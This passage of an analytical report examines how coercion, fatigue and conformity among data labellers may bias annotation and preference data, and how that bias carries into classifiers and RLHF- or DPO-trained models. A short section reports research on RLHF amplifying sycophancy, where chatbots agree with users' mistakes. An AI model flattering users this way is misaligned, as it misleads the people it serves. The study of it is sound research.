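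| Route | Expected effect on checkable tasks | Expected effect on value judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | More mistakes, mostly random | More random answers, which hide real differences of opinion |
| Fatigue | Mistakes increase over time, and lean one way if tired workers fall back on a default label | The same, probably starting with borderline texts |
| Conformity bias | Little harm, and perhaps some benefit, if the client knows the right answer | Labels lean towards the client's presumed view |
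| Changed beliefs | Familiar false claims seem true | Familiar wrongdoing seems milder |
| Selection | Little change if everyone who takes the work is competent | Labels reflect the outlook of those who stay |

Carelessness and fatigue should reduce agreement between workers, while conformity should increase it. A client that checks only agreement might therefore detect fatigue but not notice when workers are conforming out of fear.

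### Pay, effort and fear of rejection

In an influential study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. Several other researchers also found no gain in quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that extra pay did improve quality. The researchers inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and paid 1,000 American workers 50 cents each to proofread it. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. Others would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers in both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus.

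Ho and colleagues think the results differ because their workers did not know how good their work had to be. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject a submission, which denies the worker her pay and lowers her approval rating. A worker who is unsure of the standard has more reason to be careful when more money is at stake. Earlier experiments often used easy tasks, or instructions that gave workers a better idea of what was expected.

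To test this explanation, the researchers promised half the workers their basic 50 cents if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. So fear of rejection probably makes some people work harder, and treating workers better may not always improve the data. But the promise also implied that one mistake was enough, so some workers may have aimed lower.

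Finding spelling mistakes is a checkable task, and careful readers find more of them. When Ho and colleagues compared four tasks, performance bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better. Judging whether a remark is hateful may not be such a task. A worker who fears that her work will be rejected might spend the extra time trying to understand the remark or guessing how the client would judge it.

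Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label images using clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. In each group, some people earned a flat £4.50, while others could earn £3 more for accuracy. Clear rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with vague standards, and the bonus raised it by 3%. Workers with both clear rules and a bonus labelled about 87% of images correctly, but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group. A firm that pays by the item would not pay them for that extra time.

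Workers also judge whether to trust a promise of money. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, some respondents said that a bonus motivates them only if the client has a good reputation. One warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. This is one worker's opinion, but it suggests that raising pay per task may improve quality less than raising pay and guaranteeing hours.

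These trials do not show that badly paid or captive workers generally produce careless labels. Vainu's staff were pleased with the labels from Finnish prisoners, who earned very little but gained nothing by rushing.

### Whether money worries impair thinking

Poverty might also make mistakes more likely by taking up people's attention, as Anandi Mani and colleagues argued in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013). They asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about an imaginary car repair, then tested their reasoning and attention. Poorer shoppers did worse than richer ones when the repair was expensive, but about as well when it was cheap. They also tested Indian sugarcane farmers, who scored better after the harvest, when they had money, than before it.

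Later results are mixed. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey before or after payday. The group surveyed before payday had less money but did no worse on cognitive tests. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, of which some clearly replicated and others clearly did not.

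The trial most relevant to labelling took place in a workplace. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Supreet Kaur and colleagues studied low-income workers in India who earned piece rates for making disposable plates. The researchers paid some of them part of their wages early. These workers used the money to pay off debts and buy essentials, then produced about 7% more and made fewer mistakes. Their piece rate had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that they had less to worry about.

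Paying labellers promptly may therefore improve their work on checkable tasks, although the effect of scarcity on thinking is less certain than the first studies suggested. None of these experiments measured what people consider hateful or harmful, so they give no reason to think that a poor person's values are less reliable than a rich person's. Excluding poor people from labelling on that basis would be a mistake.

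### Fatigue and runs of identical labels

Labelling projects can last for months, so fatigue can build up. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After training, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, choosing from five labels such as positive, negative and neutral.

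The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that allows for matches by chance. If P is the share of label pairs that match and there are five labels to choose from,

κ = (P − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

Two students gave the same tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and about 68% of the time in the last (kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60). Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral".

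Meanwhile, the students gave longer runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were tired and kept choosing the same label without thinking much about it.

The evidence for autopilot is weaker than it first looks. Runs also occur by chance. If tweets arrive in random order and a share pᵢ of them gets label i, the average run is about

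1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²).

Around 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so an attentive student would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. A batch with more neutral tweets would lengthen the runs even for an attentive student. Researchers could check for this by shuffling each student's labels within a batch and testing whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

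Agreement was more closely related to when the students worked. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students' schedules diverged as assignments and exams approached, so academic pressure may have contributed to the decline. Students who worked at the same time may also have sometimes discussed the tweets, although they could not see one another's labels in the software. Working faster did not predict disagreement.

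This was an observational study of three people and did not vary their fatigue experimentally. It does show that an average can hide a serious decline, because kappa for the whole project was a respectable 0.76. Sama's labellers read far more disturbing texts in nine-hour shifts, so a developer using such labels has good reason to check whether those made in the afternoon differ from those made in the morning.

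### Conformity and the price of disagreement

The best evidence that labellers adopt their clients' views comes from fieldwork, such as the study of annotators in Argentina and Bulgaria by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang. When workers stay silent, researchers cannot tell from the labels whether the workers agreed, gave up or never considered an alternative. The study was not designed to count how many labels would have changed if workers had felt free to object.

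Experiments have shown that rewarding agreement can change answers, sometimes for the better. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Ho and colleagues report that, of the experiment's four schemes that tied pay to performance, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others differed significantly from the control group.

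Guessing other people's answers is a good strategy when most of them are right. It is a poor one when the client wants to know what each person thinks. Suppose a labeller finds a remark hateful but expects a share q of her colleagues to call it harmless. She earns a bonus b if she matches the majority. With many colleagues she could be almost sure of the majority's answer, so take the simplest case, in which the firm compares her with one colleague chosen at random. An honest answer earns (1 − q)b on average and a conforming one earns qb, so honesty costs her

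(2q − 1)b.

Suppose a worker privately finds a remark hateful but expects 80% of her colleagues to label it "harmless". If she earns a 10-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, answering honestly costs her 6 cents on average. If 30% of the workforce privately find the remark hateful and all of them answer "harmless" to avoid that loss, nobody labels it hateful and the labels agree perfectly.

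Losing a day's pay or a platform account costs a worker far more than 10 cents, and the loss matters more to someone without savings. This simple model therefore predicts more conformity from workers who depend heavily on the job. It also predicts that conformity will be worst on remarks where a minority sees something the majority misses, which are often the remarks a developer most needs help with.

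Workers can also conform without any financial penalty. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked people to mark statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports that labels became more consistent when workers had to answer as they thought most other workers would.

### Repeated exposure to false claims

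People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to people whose job is to review problematic content. The moderators worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that serves large technology companies. Most were in India or the Philippines, and all had been in the job for at least three months.

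In the first experiment, 199 moderators took part during their shifts. Each rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a relative difference of 7.1%. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines.

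The moderators could still tell true from false to some extent. They rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones on the six-point scale, while having seen a headline before raised its rating by 0.10 points. A 0.10-point shift could change a decision about a plausible falsehood, but it would not make moderators accept an obvious hoax.

Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy, which was to have people rate headlines for accuracy when they first saw them. They tried it first on 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, and then on 239 moderators who had not taken part in the first experiment. Half or slightly fewer of the people in each sample rated accuracy, and the rest rated how interesting the headlines were. False headlines again seemed truer on the second viewing to people who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy. For the moderators, the estimated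 benefit was 0.15 points on the six-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.28, so its size is quite uncertain.

Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one worked for Google. TaskUs also recruited the moderators and supplied data on their job experience. A firm like TaskUs has an interest in finding that a cheap prompt can solve a problem with its work. However, the first experiment's result was unflattering to TaskUs. The researchers also registered their plans in advance and published their data, which makes selective reporting harder.

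Because the moderators saw the headlines in the experiment and not on the job, the results show that experienced moderators are susceptible to repetition within one session, but not whether months of moderation had changed their beliefs. Exposure on the job might have a larger effect because moderators see the same claims many times, or a smaller one if they usually judge accuracy as they go, which was roughly the instruction in the prompt. But many labelling tasks direct attention away from accuracy. Someone sorting conspiracy theories by the group they insult, for example, has no particular reason to consider whether the theories are true.

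The result fits a large body of research. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 in studies that used headlines. When people had judged whether the claims were true at first exposure, the average effect was 0.10. This protection seems to fade after about two days, so a single training session would probably not be enough to protect someone who reads false claims every week.

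### Repeated exposure to wrongdoing, and stress

Labellers who make value judgments may come to see familiar wrongdoing as less serious. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which people judged the same misdeed less severely after reading an identical description of it several times. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron) tested this outside the laboratory by texting headlines to 607 Americans for 15 days. Some headlines were invented reports of corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 100.

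New misdeeds scored 80.85 on average and repeated ones 79.40. People also felt less angry about the repeated ones, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Each additional viewing had a smaller effect than the one before. The researchers estimated that seeing a headline 16 times lowered its rating by about 2.2 points compared with seeing it once.

That change is small, and most misdeeds would get the same label wherever the line between harmful and harmless was drawn. But the change is in one direction, and it occurred with only five texts a day. Labellers read far more than that, although they usually see different descriptions of similar acts. Pillai and colleagues expect the same effect with different descriptions, but they did not test this.

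Stress might change moral judgments too, although the evidence is thin. Youssef and colleagues (2012) put about half of 65 students through a stressful task, then gave all of them moral dilemmas. The stressed students were less willing to accept harming one person to save others when they would have to do the harm themselves. Starcke and colleagues (2011) used everyday moral conflicts and found no overall difference between stressed and unstressed people.

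A few minutes of stress in a laboratory are a poor model of trauma. A labeller with post-traumatic stress disorder might flag more texts because they remind her of something terrible, or fewer because she has become numb. Kanyanya's assessments of the Nairobi moderators recorded severe illness, but nobody compared the moderators' decisions with those of healthy colleagues, so the diagnoses are not evidence that their judgments were inaccurate.

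### Who takes the work

Hettiachchi and colleagues studied how 109 Mechanical Turk workers labelled sexist tweets. Workers' politics, personality and attitudes to women affected how often they called a tweet hate speech and how often they matched the expert labels. The researchers also cite a study by Sap and colleagues, in which people with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

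Suppose half of a workforce calls a certain kind of remark hateful 70% of the time, and the other half does so 40% of the time. Together they flag 55%. If distress then drives out half of the more sensitive group, the remaining workers will flag 50%. Because no worker's judgment has changed, the drop would not show up in any individual's record.

Researchers have good evidence that people's outlook affects their labels, and some evidence that pay and warnings affect who signs up. They have not followed a labelling workforce through a change in conditions to measure both effects together. Who signs up may also affect labels less than the example suggests. A Toronto team recruited people with and without direct experience of migration, minority religion, or sexism and homophobia, and the two groups gave ambiguous posts similar harm ratings. Asking participants to think about their experience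 affected the ratings more.

### Asking labellers to reflect

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers had written the posts to look like ordinary opinion to some readers and hateful to others. Before rating, 60 participants read a short story about a local controversy and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own lives. The software turned each conversation into a short first-person account that the participant could consult while rating. The other 44 went straight to rating.

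On a five-point scale, the people who had reflected rated the posts' harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others. They called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5% for the others, and disagreed more with one another. In a sample of written explanations, the share that relied only on a post's wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%, because people referred more often to their own experience or to arguments they had heard before.

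Some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher ratings. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed argue that the increase in disagreement counts against this, but the evidence is not decisive, because disagreement would also increase if some participants raised their ratings in response to that guess and others did not. The researchers acknowledge that their deliberately ambiguous posts probably make the effect look larger than it would be for ordinary posts.

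Whatever the explanation, a conversation changed how people judged harm, even though it involved no threat and no extra reward for any particular answer. This makes a simple comparison between prisoners and free workers harder to interpret. If the two groups labelled the same posts differently, the cause might be fear, or it might be an induction about respect and offending that one group had just sat through.

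Asking workers to reflect on their judgments can also burden them. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers which parts of their identity had affected their judgments of whether short texts were fair, and interviewed five of them afterwards. Some workers reconsidered their views, but the exercise could also leave them emotionally exposed. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the exercise changed their ratings. A refugee or prisoner might have further reasons to avoid such questions, particularly if the employer or an officer could read the answers.

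### The missing test of coercion

No published experiment appears to have varied coercion itself and measured how people then judged harmful content. Ho and colleagues varied workers' fear of losing pay, but the task was finding spelling mistakes. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues either let volunteers choose whether to give another person a mild electric shock or gave them orders. Volunteers following orders seemed to feel less responsible for the result. The experiment measured how they experienced their own actions, not how they judged other people's.

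Many online workers already face the threat of rejected work, so an experimenter could test the threat's effect by removing it for half of them, since imposing a new threat would be unethical. This half, chosen at random, would get a written guarantee that no honest answer would reduce their pay, approval rating or access to future work. Everyone would receive the same instructions and pay, and could skip any text without penalty. The texts would be borderline insults and arguments, with no graphic abuse.

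The experiment would also need to vary what the client seems to want. Before the study, two panels of reviewers, one stricter than the other, could comment on the texts. Half of the workers in each group would then see the stricter panel's comments, and the other half would see the more lenient panel's. Since both panels would be real, the researchers would not have to lie to anyone.

Suppose workers on ordinary terms flag 60% of the texts after seeing the strict comments and 40% after seeing the lenient ones, while workers with the guarantee flag 55% and 47%. The amount of conformity caused by the threat of rejection would be

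(60 − 40) − (55 − 47) = 12 percentage points.

Some of the texts should have checkable answers, such as whether they name a company. If the guarantee made workers careless, as it may have done in the proofreading experiment, their accuracy on these questions would fall. The researchers could also ask everyone to rate a few texts again a week later, with the client unable to see the answers. Workers who had only been conforming should then return to their own views, unlike those whose beliefs had changed.

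The guarantee would work only if people believed it, so the researchers would have to ask workers what they had thought would happen if they disagreed. Workers on ordinary terms should get the same guarantee after the study. The results would apply to people who fear losing a few dollars, and would probably underestimate the effect on someone who fears deportation or a longer stay in prison.

For workers like these, it would be safer to study changes that governments or institutions make for other reasons. If a country began to let migrants change employers without losing their permits, researchers could compare migrants' labels from before and after the change with those of citizens doing the same job. If only the migrants' labels shifted away from what supervisors were known to prefer, that would be good evidence that the old rule had distorted their judgments. The firm would need to have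 kept each worker's original labels with their dates, including the ones that supervisors later overruled.

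## Whether distorted labels change what models learn

Pressure on workers can shift their labels without changing the model much, because training combines thousands of labels and some errors largely cancel out. No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on coerced workers' labels with one trained on free workers' labels. The evidence comes instead from arithmetic, simulations and experiments in which researchers tested influences milder than threats, such as the layout of a screen.

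### Coin flips and conformity

Suppose 60% of workers would honestly call a certain insult unacceptable. If 30% of the workforce are too tired to read it and flip a coin, the share who call it unacceptable is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57.

If those 30% instead always give the strict answer because they think the client wants it, the share is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72.

The same number of people give unreliable answers in both cases, but coin flips move the result by 3 points and conformity moves it by 12.

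The same arithmetic applies to preference data. Suppose workers choose between a strict chatbot answer and a permissive one, and 60% honestly prefer the strict one. Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that the bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more often people choose the better one. If a share p chooses the strict answer, the gap is

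log(p / (1 − p)).

| | Everyone is honest | 30% flip a coin | 30% always choose "strict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the strict answer | 60% | 57% | 72% |
| Chance that a majority of three is strict | 65% | 60% | 81% |
| Chance that two workers agree | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry score gap | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Coin flips shrink the gap by almost a third, but they can't move the share past 50%, so the model still learns which answer most people prefer. Conformity can reverse the preference the model learns. If only 40% of workers honestly preferred the strict answer, coin flips by 30% of all workers would raise the share to 43%, while conformity by the same proportion would raise it to 58%.

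### Why more workers do not help

A larger workforce reduces sampling error. The observed share would typically miss the 72% by about 14 points with ten workers and by about 1.4 points with 1,000. But it would still settle at 72%, not the 60% that honest labels would give.

When conformity has reversed the preference, adding workers makes the wrong result more likely. If 58% of workers choose the strict answer, a majority vote among three workers is strict about 62% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 workers is strict about 95% of the time. If everyone had answered honestly, those figures would have been 35% and 2%.

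A large workforce may also contain less independent information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider workers who share a vendor, a schedule and similar distressing material. If people work in groups of n and their answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, survey statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

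For groups of 200 workers and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who supply preference data. Correlation only makes the average less precise. The bias comes from a shift that most workers share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use smaller shifts than the 12 points above. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of labels and moves those by 15 points, so the overall share moves by 3 points. That would turn an even split into 53% to 47% and add about 0.12 to the score gap. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it but presents no new data, so it does not show which size of shift is more realistic.

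### What agreement can hide

In the table, conformity raises the chance that two workers agree from 52% to 60%. A manager who judged quality by agreement would prefer the distorted labels to the honest ones. As Munir and colleagues point out, teams can also raise agreement scores by removing divergent labels or workers, which would leave a larger share of conformists.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), used a simulation to test how much agreement between labellers is enough. They created 3,000 items with known correct labels, then added errors like those human labellers make. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the faulty and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels, because it had not learned much of the noise.

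But when the simulated labellers overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and so scored well on test items that contained the same mistake. When the real pattern in the items was weak, the network's score could be misleadingly high even with a kappa above 0.8, a level many researchers treat as a sign of good data. Likewise, if frightened workers at one firm supply both the training set and the test set, a classifier that has learned their caution will look accurate.

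Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two labellers disagree. If their errors are random, one labeller's choices on those items should not help predict the other's. A pattern would suggest, for instance, that one labeller habitually picks the harsher category. However, the test can't detect a bias that both labellers share, because it leaves out the items on which they made the same mistake.

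Asking people to relabel the same texts in private can also help. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), systematic error is one possible reason workers agree with one another but change their own answers over time.

### Classifiers trained on different labels

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing workers' conditions affects the models trained on their labels. They randomly assigned 917 American workers to five versions of a task in which people marked tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. One version showed all the options on one screen. Two others asked about hate and offensiveness on successive screens, in different orders. In the remaining two, workers answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again to answer the other.

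Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three workers labelling each one. The share of hate labels ranged from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5% when workers judged the whole batch for hate first. Offensive labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. These shares varied even though nobody had threatened the workers or told them which answer to prefer.

The researchers then trained language classifiers on each set of labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts with and without the label, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. No version was clearly best. The classifiers also agreed with one another more than the labels did. For hate speech, agreement between the most common labels from different versions was 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement between the classifiers' predictions was 0.75 to 0.84. Training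 probably smoothed out much of the noise from having only three workers per tweet, but some of the difference between versions remained.

Accuracy may be a poor way to look for that difference. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call tweets offensive. They trained some classifiers on balanced labels and others on labels mostly from the less sensitive half. The unbalanced labels hardly changed how often the classifiers gave the right yes-or-no answer, but they made the predicted probabilities less accurate, especially when the two halves differed more. For example, a classifier's estimate of the probability that an insult is offensive could fall from 75% to 60%. The classifier would still label the insult offensive, but a developer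 who blocks only texts scoring above 70% would no longer block it.

Labellers' stereotypes can also bias their labels systematically. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), 857 Americans rated eight social groups on traits such as intelligence, then labelled posts that mentioned those groups. Participants gave about 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave that group for competence on an eight-point scale. This suggests that they were slightly less alert to attacks on groups they thought less capable.

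The researchers also trained a classifier 100 times on posts labelled by research assistants. It made more mistakes about groups that are less associated with competence in ordinary English. Groups with a competence score one point higher had about 20% fewer false alarms and 10% fewer missed cases.

That result does not prove that the stereotypes passed from the labellers to the classifier. The researchers estimated the stereotypes from word associations in Wikipedia text rather than measuring the research assistants' own views. The classifier was also built on a language model that could have already learned the same associations from its training text. The layout experiment is stronger causal evidence because Kern and colleagues assigned the conditions at random.

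### Preference data and language models

Recent experiments on preference data have found larger effects. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed chatbot answers with first names that Americans tend to associate with a particular gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators, designed to prefer some of the names, then voted on pairs of answers. When two answers differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, the one with the Black-coded name won about two-thirds of the time.

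The researchers trained language models on these votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model from people's choices without a separate scoring model. In the smaller of their two main models, training raised the probability given to Black-coded names from 52% to 99%, and to names associated with women from 50% to 96%. The model's preferences were much stronger than those of the voters, who had chosen these names two times in three.

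An idealised formula helps explain the jump. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(score gap / λ).

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give the strict and the permissive answer. With the penalty λ at 0.5, honest labels would lead it to choose the strict answer 69% of the time, and labels distorted by conformity 87% of the time, so a 12-point distortion in the labels becomes an 18-point distortion in its answers. With a much weaker penalty of 0.1, even honest labels would produce the strict answer about 98% of the time, so conformity would add little. Conformity does far more damage where it reverses the majority. If only 40% honestly preferred the strict answer, the chatbot trained with the 0.1 penalty should give it about 2% of the time,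 but the distorted labels would raise this to 96%. Real training usually stops short of these ideal results.

Ferrara and colleagues also used votes from 227 real annotators, who tended to favour longer answers and answers with formatting such as headings. The two preferences were about equally strong. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer, but barely changed how often either used formatting. The strength of a bias in the labels therefore does not reliably predict how much it will change a model's behaviour. Longer answers are sometimes better, so part of the added length may reflect good judgment.

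Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, a bias closer to conformity. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models, which score answers for use in training, gave the agreeing answers higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

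The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less likely to on prompts where they favoured correction. Stronger selection amplifies a bias already present in the scores. The study does not show how much of that bias came from the people who labelled the reward models' training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of its tests of several superficial biases, so a reward model can make errors that its labellers did not.

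### What weakens the effect

Written policies leave workers with fewer cases where they have to guess. Suppose clear rules settle 80% of texts, and conformity shifts labels on the rest by 12 points. The average shift across all texts would be 2.4 points, but the borderline texts would still be shifted by 12.

Expert review can help in a similar way. If independent experts check a random tenth of the labels and correct every distorted one they find, a 12-point shift falls to 10.8 points. They would reduce it further by concentrating on borderline texts. Auditors who work for the client are less useful here, because they will see no mistake when a worker has correctly guessed the client's view. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks for labels that change over time. These can show that workers have become stricter, but they won't reveal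 a bias that was there from the start.

AI-generated labels reduce the share of the data that comes from people under pressure, but not necessarily those people's influence. In Mo and colleagues' project, people decided the labels only for conversations on which AI models disagreed, so any human bias would have been concentrated in the hard cases. For *HarmThoughts*, an AI model worked from human examples, so any bias in those examples could have spread across the whole dataset. People who only check an AI model's labels may correct little, since Munir and colleagues report that workers tend to confirm plausible machine suggestions.

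Later training may also override what a model learned from distorted labels, especially if it uses other people's judgments or written rules. The model's starting point matters too. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the change in a behaviour depends partly on

p(1 − p),

where p is how often the model already behaves that way. This is 0.25 for a model that agrees with users' mistakes half the time and about 0.01 for one that does so 1% of the time. With the same difference in scores, a little training would have about 25 times less effect on the second model. That is some reassurance about behaviour a model almost never shows, but not about borderline requests, where its answers already vary.

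Developers can also correct a bias directly if they know what to look for. Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates how much each annotator favours a named feature, such as length, and removes that preference during training. It eliminated 81–95% of the shift from the simulated biases and about half of the extra length from the real votes. The method works only if software can recognise the feature in each answer, and a preference for any feature that nobody names stays in the model. A preference for what workers think their supervisor wants would be much harder to specify than a preference for length.

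Better software also cannot correct a bias that all annotators share equally. If they all favour strict answers by the same amount, their votes look exactly as they would if strict answers were better. Differences between annotators can be detected from their votes if they judge overlapping sets of answers, so a developer could have captive and free workers judge the same pairs and estimate how far the two groups differ. This comparison is impossible if all the workers are under the same pressure. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating each annotator's estimated bias as personal data, a sensible precaution when the annotator is a prisoner or a migrant whose supervisor might want to see it.

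### When answer keys punish dissent

Many firms test workers with gold-standard items, which are questions whose answers the client has already decided. These are good at catching carelessness, because someone who flips a coin on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

The same test can do harm when the items are value judgments. Suppose a client picks ten borderline insults, decides that all of them are unacceptable and drops anyone who scores below eight. Suppose the workforce has 30 conformists, who always give the strict answer, and 70 honest workers, who each have a 60% chance of giving it on any insult, independently of their other answers. All the conformists would pass, but only about 12 of the honest workers (17%) would. The share of strict labels on new texts would rise from 72% to 89%, and the client would believe that quality had improved.

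The test also gives honest workers a reason to become conformists, especially if they depend heavily on the job.

Clients can avoid most of this by using gold-standard items only where a fact or a written rule settles the answer. Some of those items should go against what a nervous worker would expect. For example, a worker might assume the client wants a news report flagged because it quotes a slur, even though the policy plainly allows it. A worker who flags everything doubtful would get that item wrong. A worker who knows the policy well but hides her own preferences would still pass, so a high score is not evidence that her preference data is sincere.

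### Coercion and ordinary differences between people

Even if prisoners and free workers label the same texts differently, the difference may have nothing to do with coercion. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) measures annotation bias by comparing the labels of people with different social attributes, without assuming that either group is right. This kind of comparison can show that two groups differ, but not that either was coerced.

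Models also differ depending on who rates the data, even when raters are free to say what they think. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 paid participants in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained only on ratings from women, White participants or liberals differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points from those trained only on ratings from men, Black participants or conservatives, respectively. Munir and colleagues cite a similar result from a system that lets developers choose whose views to count. Changing the mix of people altered 14% of its toxicity decisions.

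Ali and colleagues also found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's answer. This is a good reason to keep disagreement in the data, but doing so helps only if workers felt able to disagree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish a worker's lasting traits from her state while she works. A migrant's experiences may lead her to judge insults about foreigners more strictly than a citizen would, whatever job she is in. If she becomes more lenient whenever a particular supervisor is on duty, her experience of migration is a poor explanation for the change. Shift records and label timestamps could show such a change if the firm compares similar texts labeled under the same rules.

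Developers need to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. When a group's honest views are under-represented, a developer can recruit more of its members or give their labels more weight. Eckman and colleagues' method adds weight by copying labels from the under-represented group. In their simulation, this corrected the predicted probabilities for offensive language, but for hate speech, which was rarer, it helped only with the most ambiguous tweets.

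Reweighting labels to match the population a model will serve can increase the error if the labels are not honest. Suppose migrants make up a quarter of a workforce but half of that population. They would honestly flag 70% of a certain kind of insult, but they flag only 40% because they fear their supervisor, while the other workers honestly flag 50%. With honest labels, the correctly weighted figure would be 60%. The raw figure is 47.5%, and reweighting lowers it to 45% because it gives more weight to the answers migrants gave out of fear.

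## Which safeguards and alternatives answer the problem

Weighting a frightened worker's labels differently cannot make them honest, so a remedy has to change her working conditions. Those conditions can be bad in five ways. She may not know what she will have to read, or someone may threaten her if she refuses. The firm may pay her an unfairly small share of what her work is worth. She may need the job too badly to complain, and the texts may make her ill.

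| Defect | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Specific warnings, sample texts and a paid trial | A worker who knows what is coming may still be unable to refuse it |
| Coercion | Refusal without loss of pay, status or privileges | Low wages, and illness among those who carry on |
| Exploitation | Higher pay | Threats, distress and the fear of losing a better job |
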